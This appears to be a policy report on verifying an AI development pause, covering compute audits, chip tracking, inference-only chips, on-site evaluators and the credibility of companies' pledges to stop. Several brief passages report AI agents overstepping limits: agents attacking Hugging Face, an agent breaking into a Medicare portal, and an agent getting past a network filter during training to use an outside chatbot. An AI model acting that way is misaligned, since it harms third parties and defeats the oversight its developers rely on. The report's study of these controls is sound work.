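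Larsen and Dean would use the reports to enforce a 15% cap on the share of compute used for capability research. They roughly estimate that a cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a very rapid rise in capabilities once AI does most AI research) by a year. They do not think a year is enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable. They say they are not very confident in any single detail. A company that cut capability research from 66% to 15% of its compute, while doubling its total compute every year, would be back to its original amount of capability research compute after about two years.

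Their colleague Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every way of pacing needs something similar, unless governments switch the chips off. The waiting period that Amodei proposes before a new model may help to build its successor is a good test of his argument, since it doesn't mention compute. An auditor would have to confirm that none of the company's internal jobs used the restricted model. The company could also get around the restriction by releasing the model to customers, having an outside firm use it for research and bringing the results back in. To rule out both, the auditor needs a full account of the company's chips and some idea of what its outside partners are doing. Lifland has "medium" confidence in the argument as a whole.

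### Finding and counting the chips

An audit depends on an accurate list of chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that compute is easier to count than most other inputs to AI, because few companies have much of it and inspectors can measure it in several ways. Large purchases also leave records. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the statistician William Fithian says that an American business that buys $10 million of computer equipment will certainly tell the tax authorities, because otherwise it loses a large deduction.

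Smuggled chips do not leave such records. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, adds that governments may hold large numbers of chips in military data centres that they will not open to anyone. Some might even stockpile chips because they expect a pause. An honest government would then have trouble proving it had no hidden stock.

The United States has begun to track more of the chip trade. According to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, a rule of 16 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. The rule treats data centres that do not answer questions about their customers as possible violators. Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. They may supply buyers headquartered in the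 United States without one if they report the shipments every month.

The American government wrote this rule to slow China, so it would need changes before it could help verify a pause. If each H100 performs 5 × 10^14 operations a second, 760 of them would need about a month to reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft prohibits training, and more than eight years to reach 10^26. A limit of this size can therefore obstruct frontier training but cannot enforce a low cap. The rule does not yet cover data centres inside the United States. ChinaTalk doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce it, because President Trump successfully pressed for Jensen Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia after a scandal over diverted chips.

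### Evaluators and inspectors on site

Monitors working inside an AI company can notice what a list of chips does not show. The Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026) reports that Anthropic committed in September 2026 to admitting independent monitors and that OpenAI said it would follow. An embedded evaluator with an employee's access could ask why a job labelled as customer service was using a training program, or why a safety team had suddenly received thousands of extra chips.

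AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors could do much of this work with simple methods, combining digital records with staff interviews and physical checks of the hardware. It compares hiding an unapproved training run from them to getting an aircraft off a runway without the control tower noticing.

Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a company that assessed catastrophic AI risk for the US government, is much less confident. He told Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that the United States does not currently have the technology to be sure that China has stopped. The two views are compatible if they describe different situations. Inspectors do not need advanced technology where they can enter freely and question anyone. But between hostile states, the host decides which sites inspectors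 can enter, and each government must worry about sites it does not know exist.

An evaluator at Anthropic or OpenAI has a similar problem on a smaller scale, because the company could rent chips elsewhere or have a partner do the work. The companies also made their commitments voluntarily and can withdraw them. Evaluators may raise fewer alarms if they expect to lose access for doing so. A law could give them a right to stay, and it would also need to make someone other than the company responsible for hiring and paying them.

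### Chips that cannot train new models

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed what they call a hardwired pause. Chip makers would stop producing chips that can train frontier models and would make inference-only chips instead. Inference means using a finished model, for instance to answer a question. The new chips would restrict certain operations that training requires but inference does not. Designers could go further and build chips that run only models that have passed safety standards.

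Two of the researchers, Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, told Nautilus that the pause might last about ten years if both the United States and China took part. It would rely on only a few companies being able to make advanced chips. The Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines that print them, and it depends on mirrors from one German firm, Zeiss. The supply of chips suitable for training would run down, so governments would not have to inspect every data centre for ever.

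Until then, they would have to watch the chips that already exist. Fithian thinks the scale of frontier training makes this manageable even with imperfect tools. He estimates that OpenAI needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. Anyone cheating would have to take over a similar number of chips and persuade everyone that they were being used for something else.

His argument is good for large fleets, but weaker for small ones as training methods improve. Suppose a state hid 5,000 chips. A run that took five months on 100,000 chips would take more than eight years on those chips. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, the state could wait two years and then finish the run in about eleven months, matching Astra less than three years into the pause. Astra would be an old model by then, but if systems at its level were dangerous in the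 wrong hands, or could speed up research on their successors, matching it might be enough to undermine the agreement. Three of the researchers acknowledge in Mint that the length of the pause would depend on how fast training becomes more efficient.

They list other difficulties. Countries might not keep to the pause without a sufficiently complete census of existing chips. Inspectors would have to monitor chip factories strictly. The companies that owned the approved models could become monopolists, since nobody could train a competitor. Chips that hold a single model in their circuits already exist, but few customers want one while new models replace old ones so quickly. A pause would make these chips more attractive.

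Inference-only chips also don't help show when training can safely resume. Neither does inference-only verification, where inspectors check that ordinary chips are only running permitted models, which they could do by repeating a random sample of the declared work and comparing the results. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, contrasts this with training verification, which checks that a training run stays within agreed limits. Training verification is technically harder but would let some training continue, and she warns against relying almost entirely on the easier kind. Governments need both kinds to lift a conditional pause in stages, because someone has to confirm that the first permitted run is no larger than promised.

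Work on existing models also needs some supervision, because a model can become more capable if it gets more compute when answering or if programmers connect it to better tools. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring or controlling models in use and found that fifteen rest on technology that companies already sell. None was adequate against a highly capable state that ran the models itself. Commercial tools that let a cloud provider catch a careless customer would therefore not reassure rival governments.

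### What could be in place now

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) graded many of these methods. "High" meant that no technical obstacle remained, "medium" that real use would take significant effort, and "low" that nobody had even a working prototype or that important parts of the idea were undefined. The state of some of these methods has changed since then.

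| Means | Grade in 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments | High | US licences and monthly reports for some exports, with enforcement in doubt |
| Inspecting data centres | High | No US–Chinese agreement provides for it |
| Auditors inside companies | Medium | Voluntary promises by Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Inference-only chips | Medium | Some single-model chips exist, but no country requires them |
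| Chips that report their own location or restrict their own use | Low | Mostly designs |
| Audited compute disclosures | Not graded | A proposal from November 2026 |

A high grade means only that the technology is ready. Inspectors could already count the chips in a Chinese data centre, for example, but China has not agreed to let them in.

No single check in the table would be enough, so most designs combine several. One design has six layers that states could eventually use together: security features inside the chips, two separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three layers that rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If each layer independently caught 40% of violations, the six together would catch about 95%. But a state that can intimidate one whistleblower can probably intimidate others, and someone who learns to deceive one device may be able to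 deceive the next. If the six layers were only as effective as three independent ones, they would catch about 78%. Engineers have yet to build or stress-test much of the equipment, so the true rates could be much lower.

In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, MIRI gives a first outline of how verification equipment might fit together and invites experts to find faults in the design on paper before anyone tries to break it in a laboratory. Ideally, inspectors would learn that a data centre was following the rules without learning anything about its customers.

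A pause need not wait for this equipment, but it would be more disruptive without it. Barnett suggests that, as a last resort, states could disconnect their AI chips from power and let inspectors from rival states confirm it. This would be fairly easy to verify, but people would lose the use of existing models too. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, likewise concludes that a treaty signed today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that better verification tools would then allow governments to turn them back on. If that is right, the missing technology mainly determines how much of the economy a pause would disrupt, which affects whether any government would agree to one.

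### Whether slowing needs the same monitoring as stopping

Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, claims that governments need largely the same infrastructure to slow or steer AI development as to halt it. If he is right, supporters of pacing and supporters of a pause can build the same monitoring system and argue later about how to use it. MIRI wants a halt, but Lifland, whose group is working on pacing, reaches a similar conclusion.

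The arguments for combining a pause with compute reporting are most convincing on the location of chips. Suppose one law forbids training above 10^26 FLOP and another limits capability research to 15% of a company's compute. A developer could evade either law by using a data centre that the authority doesn't know about. To enforce either one, the authority therefore needs a count of existing chips, records of new sales, and some way to search for chips missing from both.

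Checking how companies use their chips is harder under a slowdown than under a halt. An inspector can verify that a data centre is off by checking the power supply, but to verify a ban on large training runs, the inspector has to distinguish training from inference. Under a 15% limit, somebody also has to judge whether each research project improves capabilities, and may have to read the code. So slowing AI development needs most of the equipment for a halt and much more judgement. A government with a working pacing scheme would have nearly everything it needed to enforce a domestic pause, but one that had built only enough to confirm a shutdown could not run a pacing scheme with it.

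Barnett makes an exception for governments that will accept much less certainty. They may not need to monitor training comprehensively if they rely mainly on legal liability, or on companies to report the results of their own safety frameworks. This exception covers much of what the law requires today. Under SB 53, a company can publish its framework and report critical incidents without any official learning how many chips it has. The EU requires developers to notify the Commission of large models, but this gives officials only one figure, which the developer calculates itself.

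Compute reporting helps considerably with checking that a pause is kept if someone audits it, because the audited account is also the baseline for finding undeclared training runs. A government can use evaluation commitments and incident disclosure to decide when to stop, but they hardly help it check that everyone has stopped. A country could adopt strict versions of both and still be unable to show a rival that its data centres were idle.

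Barnett also argues that slowing down for long requires international verification, because a country that slows alone falls behind. ChinaTalk disputes how soon this matters, because Chinese developers learn from American models and copy methods American companies have already proved. If American companies slow down, Chinese ones have less to copy. A cut in American research compute would reduce the American lead but probably not eliminate it. On this account, the United States could begin with domestic audits and seek mutual inspection later, but it could not sustain a ten-year pause with domestic audits alone.

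Fist, Khan and colleagues do not know whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its costs, but in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* they recommend developing verification tools faster, a measure they would support even if the dangers of automated AI research proved unlikely. This gives some support to the idea of a shared infrastructure, although they endorse research on tools, which is a much smaller step than admitting inspectors.

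### When inspection reveals too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that two states often fail to limit weapons that both would rather not build, because the monitoring needed to detect cheating can also expose secrets and so weaken a state's security. When no level of inspection is both revealing enough for one side and safe enough for the other, the two sides keep arming. One of their cases is Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War of 1991.

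In the stag hunt, suppose that v = 0.5 and a country believes there is a 40% chance that its rival will cheat undetected. Pausing is still better than rushing, by 0.045. Closer mutual inspection would cut the chance to 20%, but would also expose secrets that the country values at 0.1. The advantage of pausing would then fall to 0.01, even though cheating is half as likely. At v = 0.2, a pause that both sides keep is only 0.04 better than rushing, so a loss of 0.1 from inspection would make pausing worse than rushing even if nobody cheats.

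One advantage of data centres is that inspectors can examine them in stages. Counting the chips and measuring the power supply reveals a country's total computing capacity, which satellite pictures and sales records already show in part. Patterns of power use and network traffic can suggest whether the chips are training a model and which workloads matter most to the owner. Inspectors who read the code and data can say much more about what a job is for, but they will also learn the methods that make the model good. If they can copy the model itself, the host may quickly lose its most valuable asset.

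Checking a complete shutdown would therefore reveal the fewest secrets. A cap on training runs needs somewhat closer inspection. Checking Amodei's waiting period or the 15% limit requires access that American companies might give an American auditor, but that the United States and China would not readily give each other. Military data centres are even harder to check, because even the number of chips may be secret.

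The conflict is greatest when a country wants to resume. Carlsmith points out that a domestic regulator can review a company's safety case and keep its secrets from competitors. An international reviewer would have staff who come from the rival country or might secretly work for it. If the United States had to explain its training methods to prove that its next model was safe, it would have to assume that China would soon learn them. Any hidden project would also benefit, which would shorten how long the pause could hold. The leading country has the most secrets to lose, and in the stag hunt it also needs the most assurance before it will pause.

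A pause with no procedure for resuming would avoid this problem, but Carlsmith considers such a pause a serious policy failure, partly because it would leave no room for approving models that had become safe. He suggests that AI tools might help with verification and evaluation, or that governments might find more neutral reviewers. Cryptographers are also working on zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement, such as that a run used less than 10^24 FLOP, without revealing the information behind it. Such a proof can show that a declared run stayed within its limit, but it cannot rule out a second run in an undeclared building.

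Barnett expects state-run research to raise the same difficulty, since a government that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres will probably keep them out of its classified AI programmes. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition that focused on compute could still be reasonably confident, for a few years and perhaps longer, that nobody was building a catastrophic system. He is much less hopeful about pauses that last for decades.

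### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have taken a small step towards discussing how to check a pause. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on superintelligence, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange was due by November. Before the meeting, the Center for American Progress had urged the two governments to use the meeting to gain time for the control of AI to catch up with the technology.

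Under a pause, an incident channel would be most useful for dealing with false alarms. It can't verify the pause, because a cheating government could use it to deny everything and it gives neither side a right to inspect the other. If the two sides carried out 24 inspections a year between them, and each inspection had a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 71%. In a stag hunt, a country that believes its rival has started to rush does best to rush as well, so one unexplained alarm could end a pause that both sides were keeping. With the channel, the accused government could explain within hours what had happened and offer a visit to confirm it.

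An AI incident could cause the same confusion. If an American agent broke into a Chinese network by accident, as OpenAI's agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, Beijing might take the intrusion for an attack or for evidence of a secret programme. OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia. A channel between governments would be no faster unless the developer had to tell its own government first, and the United States still mostly lacks such reporting duties.

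The two governments could also compare methods before they agree on any limit. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that they could discuss their general approaches to testing if they find direct technical exchanges too risky. It adds that China has written the world's most detailed AI regulations over the past four years and has practical experience that American officials could learn from. Such talks reveal few secrets and could settle what an inspector would count as a forbidden model, though neither side would learn from them whether the other was training one.

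## Making a promise to stop believable

Verification can show a government that its rivals have stopped, but first somebody has to promise to stop, and others have to take the promise seriously. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He gave up nothing by making that promise, and the company would have the most to lose when the time came to keep it, so outsiders have reason to doubt it even if he means it.

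### Why the promise is hard to keep

Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of what a stop would cost. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of the prospectus for the company's share sale, puts revenue in the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the quarter before. If a six-week stop delayed that growth by six weeks, revenue would be about 16% lower than otherwise, or $2.6 billion a quarter. After another year of such growth, the same stop would cost about $11.7 billion a quarter. These figures are too high, because existing models would go on attracting customers during a stop. But the cost would still rise as the company grew, and the model that most needs stopping will probably also be its most valuable yet.

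Anthropic has also signed contracts that give it a reason to keep going. It must pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and it can't cancel most of the deals, according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes. That is $45 billion to $64 billion a year whether or not it trains anything, though it could use the chips to serve customers. But in June it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, enough to cover two to three years of those payments, so it could survive a long stop.

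A company might not want to stop, even if it thought the danger was great. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) explains why with made-up figures. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly and a 60% chance if anyone else does. If a rival will build it anyway, Anthropic makes things worse by stopping alone, and should do so only if its own odds fall below 60%. A sincere company could therefore find a good reason to continue whenever a less careful rival was close behind. Separately, thezvi finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or of how the company would discover that it couldn't.

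Reputation is also a weaker restraint here than in ordinary business. A supplier that breaks its word loses customers the next year. But if a developer refuses to give up a model that puts it permanently ahead, or that causes a catastrophe, no one may be able to punish it afterwards.

### Costly signals

States have a similar problem when they threaten war, because a government that would never fight still has reason to say it will. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1997), distinguishes two ways for leaders to be believed. They can tie their hands by making it worse for themselves to back down, for instance by making a public threat that voters would punish them for abandoning. Or they can sink costs by spending something upfront that they can't recover, such as the money it takes to mobilise troops. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average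 by tying their hands, but this also raises the risk of war because it makes backing down harder.

The difference matters for a promise to stop because tied hands, unlike sunk costs, change what the developer will want to do later. Money already sunk is gone whatever the developer decides, and observers can only infer from it what kind of company would have spent it.

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner (2023) applied this theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They used four kinds of costly signal. In the table below, the deposit is hypothetical and the other examples come from 2026.

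| Kind | When the cost falls | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if the promise is broken | A developer deposits money that it forfeits if it trains past an agreed limit |
| Sunk costs | At the start, for good | OpenAI publishes training figures that companies normally keep secret |
| Instalment costs | Repeatedly, while the commitment lasts | OpenAI's monitoring uses about a fifth as much compute as the work it covers |
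| Reducible costs | At the start, but the signaller may earn them back | Anthropic moves sensitive training to isolated computers, which also protects its trade secrets |

A signal of intent is informative only if a company without that intent would find it too expensive. Suppose a delay costs any developer $5 billion in sales, a careful developer values the added safety at $3 billion, and a reputation for care is worth $3 billion to either kind. The careful developer delays because it gains $6 billion for $5 billion. The careless one does not, because it would gain only the $3 billion reputation. If the delay costs $2 billion instead, both will delay and observers can't tell them apart. The same happens at $5 billion if more people start to reward a reputation for care and it becomes worth $6 billion.

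An observer judging a company's conduct by this standard needs to know what the company gave up by acting, whether outsiders could see the act, whether the company could undo it, and who would punish a breach.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Seven AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023, and nine more joined later, but none of them promised to stop any of their work. Their commitments included having experts attack their models before release, keeping unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) secret, and publishing reports on what their models could do.

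Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. For protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54%. A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise, because it may have good security that it prefers not to describe. But a promise does little for a company's credibility if outsiders can't tell whether the company kept it.

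The commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024 came much closer to a promise to stop. Each signatory agreed to publish a framework defining when a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy the model at all if it could not keep the risks below that level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published frameworks, when 20 had signed. Publishing a framework is easy, and anyone can see whether a company has done it, yet eight signatories had apparently not done so. Giving up a model would be much harder, and each company sets its own threshold and judges whether it has reached it. The governments at the summit attached no penalty to a breach.

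### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic had gone further than most. Its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause training whenever its models became too capable for its safeguards, whatever its rivals were doing. This was an attempt to bind itself. Customers, recruits and critics all knew about the pledge, so Anthropic could expect to face consequences for abandoning it.

Anthropic abandoned the pledge in February 2026. Under its new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The change appears to have done the company little harm. Nine months later, investors bought $81.3 billion of its shares in the largest stock market debut in history, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Some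 recruits or customers may have gone elsewhere, but the company doesn't seem to have lost anything on the scale of a frontier training run. If audiences punish a broken promise this lightly, a company can't bind itself much by making one in public.

In Anthropic's defence, it changed the policy openly, before it had to decide whether to honour the old one, and a promise it never meant to keep would have been worse. The new promise is also easier to believe, because a company that pauses only while it is ahead gives up part of its lead but does not fall behind. However, the promise does not apply in a close race, which is when a pause would be most useful.

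Anthropic made another conditional offer in June, to slow down if all its rivals did. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software engineer's blog post, calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept" because one rival will always refuse. This criticism is too dismissive if the AI race is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to stop if the others do. Offering to stop together would then be in the company's own interest, so the offer would be credible without a penalty. But the others would still have to accept, and there would have to be some way to check that they kept to the agreement.

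### The halts of 2026

Developers stopped or delayed more work in 2026 than in any earlier year, though some had no choice. Fortune (2026) reported in July that export controls had forced Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and that officials had made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These cases show that a government can force a company to suspend or delay a model, but not whether either company would do so willingly. The table below lists voluntary halts.

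| Date | Company | What stopped | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | General release of Mythos | Affected release only |
| Summer | Anthropic | Some cybersecurity evaluations and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks; the largest planned run waited until 28 August |
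| September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | Until it was confident in new safeguards |
| October | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Further training of the same base model planned |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks; smaller research continued |
| From November | Anthropic | General release of some new frontier models | Until it can detect misuse better |

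OpenAI's August pause followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company also moved resources to safety work. Outsiders had only OpenAI's own account of what had stopped, and the company could restart whenever it liked. OpenAI was also not acting on an earlier public promise to stop on a given date or after a given result. The pause therefore gives some evidence of OpenAI's priorities but hardly any of whether it keeps its promises.

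OpenAI went further in September, when it halted nearly all work on its most capable models after an agent got past a network filter during training and used an outside chatbot. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Altman and Brockman later said the decision put the company at a competitive disadvantage, and that OpenAI made it without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards.

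The pause's cost to OpenAI is hard to estimate. OpenAI was so short of computing power that month that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Chips not training a model can serve customers, so OpenAI may have recovered some of the cost. The pause also protected OpenAI from causing another incident while investigators were still looking into the last one, so a company that cared only about its legal position might have done the same.

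GPT-6.1 Astra is in some ways better evidence. OpenAI gave up sales of a finished product because, according to the Wall Street Journal, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Anyone could see that OpenAI did not release it. A newspaper reported the reason, rather than the chief executive announcing it in an essay, so it is less likely that OpenAI cancelled the release to impress people. But a replacement was not far off. The training scores that OpenAI published at the end of November include a GPT-6.2, which thezvi considers a huge leap over GPT-5.2.

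Publishing those scores was a different sort of signal, because it meant giving up valuable information. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that companies usually treat such scores as trade secrets. Jakub Pachocki acknowledged that they give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, and OpenAI can't take them back. However, InfoCom points out that outsiders can't check the figures, and a company could publish invented scores without revealing any secret. If the scores are genuine, they show that OpenAI will give up something to get a shared limit, but not that it would stop when it reached one.

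### The White House Accord

Most of these acts were decisions by a single company. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* that Trump called it "morally binding".

Signing required very little of the companies. The accord's deadlines are its best feature, because outsiders can check by the end of January 2027 whether each company has hired its outside auditor and convened its oversight committee. But the auditor can only compare a company's conduct with the rules that company has adopted, and the accord does not require a rule about stopping. Any punishment for a breach would have to come from the public or from Trump, who said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord. He opposes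 slowing AI down, so he would be unlikely to punish a company for going too fast.

The accord could still be a framework for something stricter. Altman, as quoted by thezvi, wrote that the companies had agreed under it to establish safety standards, and that discussing a limit based on perplexity could serve that purpose. If the companies adopted such a limit, the auditors would have something definite to check.

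### Six weeks and fourteen days

Anthropic's delay became public on 26 October, in the prospectus for its share sale. The company said it had put off pre-training a new frontier model for more than a month to guard against the theft of its weights. It also warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Five weeks later, Amodei announced the delay in his essay as a step towards pacing. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he said no security incident had prompted it.

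Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead was three months, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of it. Anthropic also made other sacrifices. According to UA.News, it is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. The security work is late progress on a 2023 White House commitment to protect unreleased model weights, the commitment on which companies scored worst.

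A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested, less flatteringly, that Anthropic may have just finished pre-training some models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. Outsiders can't rule this out. Another commenter replied that Amodei had spoken so publicly that an insider would expose a fake. *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is otherwise hostile to Anthropic, gives a better reason to believe him. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so something was probably moved.

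Securities law is one of the few outside means of punishing a frontier developer for lying about a pause. It covers what the company tells investors about its conduct and plans, but it does not oblige Anthropic to pause again. Shareholders who lost money because of a pause would also be more likely to complain about the loss than about a broken promise to stop.

According to thezvi, a single special share gives Anthropic's founders 50.1% of the votes on normal matters. This makes it easier for them to keep a promise that investors dislike, since nobody can outvote them, but it also means that no ordinary shareholder could make them keep it.

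The rise in Anthropic's share price is weak evidence that investors thought the delay was cheap. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that the shares rose about 8% on the morning of the essay. But the prospectus had already disclosed the delay, so its cost should have been in the price by then. A big index provider was also adding the shares that day, which forced some funds to buy them.

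The prospectus gives more reason to doubt Anthropic's intentions than the share price does. thezvi reads it as saying that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if its rivals don't, but will pace its work only if the whole industry does. He also thinks its core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and says Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. The company has thus told investors that its future depends on the same process it wants Congress to slow down.

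Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help to improve later ones is an instalment cost, because the company incurs it again with every such model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the wait is far too short. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 km/h to 50, when the only safe course is to stop. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85. On his optimistic assumption that self-improving AI would need six more generations of Claude to reach the level he fears, the waits would delay it by 84 days in total.

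*Same Song, New Ticker* adds that Amodei does not say who checks the 14 days or records which jobs used the new model. Anthropic could easily fix this by letting its embedded evaluators inspect the job records and publish their findings. The wait would be no longer, and each time someone other than Anthropic would have confirmed that it kept a small promise.

### Regulatory capture and the "Race to the Top"

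Some critics think a company gives up nothing by calling for a slowdown, because it also benefits. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere, but describes his September plan as a set of proposals that all help Anthropic and that the company can revise as soon as they get in its way. He observes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public. He mainly objects to letting companies appoint themselves as regulators. He argues that bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines, and that without that threat outside monitors come to resemble Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at the energy company Enron.

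A closely related charge is regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports the views of Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up. He argues that rules designed for frontier laboratories, which can afford many lawyers, let the leading companies write the rules and shut others out. He also complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about aligning the officials with the power to stop it. Le Pogam runs an AI company, so he too has an interest in the question.

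Amodei says Anthropic has tried to spare smaller firms. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, for example, place their main burdens on companies with revenue of $500 million or more. According to Lawfare, start-ups dispute that such exemptions spare them the extra cost of compliance. They may be right, for instance if large customers demand the same paperwork from every supplier. But an exempt start-up still bears far less of the burden than Anthropic does.

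Anthropic's lobbying gives the critics a better argument. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department go to court to stop a model, and only if the model was about to cause over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden state rules on incident reporting. Two days later, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would change the wording on state rules, and Amodei's November essay opposes overriding most state regulation. The text of the next bill deserves more weight than the essay, because the company would bear the consequences if the bill passed.

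Amodei answers the general charge with what he calls the "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that a responsible practice is possible and competitors adopt it because they want the same recruits and customers. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of that practice. He says that after a few employees do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in it. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

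thezvi considers this a "cool dynamic" but suspects that some candidates mention a practice only because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also thinks that the safety practices at the top are still badly inadequate, which makes it a poor bargain to race for both safety and capability.

The events of autumn 2026 partly support Amodei. OpenAI promised to admit embedded evaluators soon after Anthropic did, and both companies stopped some training. But thezvi reports that neither has given evaluators the full access it promised, because sharing trade secrets turned out to be expensive and annoying. OpenAI's pauses also had an obvious cause in its own accidents, so they are doubtful evidence that it was following Anthropic. Google, by contrast, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. Competitors seem to copy a visible practice more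 readily when doing so does not make them fall behind. Amodei himself wrote that only law can ensure widespread compliance.

### Antitrust law and a joint slowdown

Companies could avoid losing ground to each other if they slowed down together. Siddiqui, citing a Bloomberg story, reports that Altman raised the idea of joining rival laboratories in a voluntary safety pause at a staff meeting in September. The day after that report, Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He added that some useful forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support".

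The likely obstacle in the United States is antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially hostile to agreements to limit output. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed to postpone better models, a court might treat this as an agreement to sell customers a worse product. A good motive would not necessarily protect them. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

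Informal approval from the White House would not be enough either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Court held that officials' knowledge and tacit approval of a price-fixing scheme did not make it legal. The companies that signed the accord should therefore not assume that it protects an agreement to slow down from antitrust law.

Antitrust law still allows each company to slow down on its own, and all of them to obey a law that requires it. Companies can usually develop common safety standards too, as long as these do not become a disguised limit on output. Congress could also pass an antitrust exemption. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims for voluntary agreements that the government has formally approved for national defence. The government used the Act during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate makers of medical supplies.

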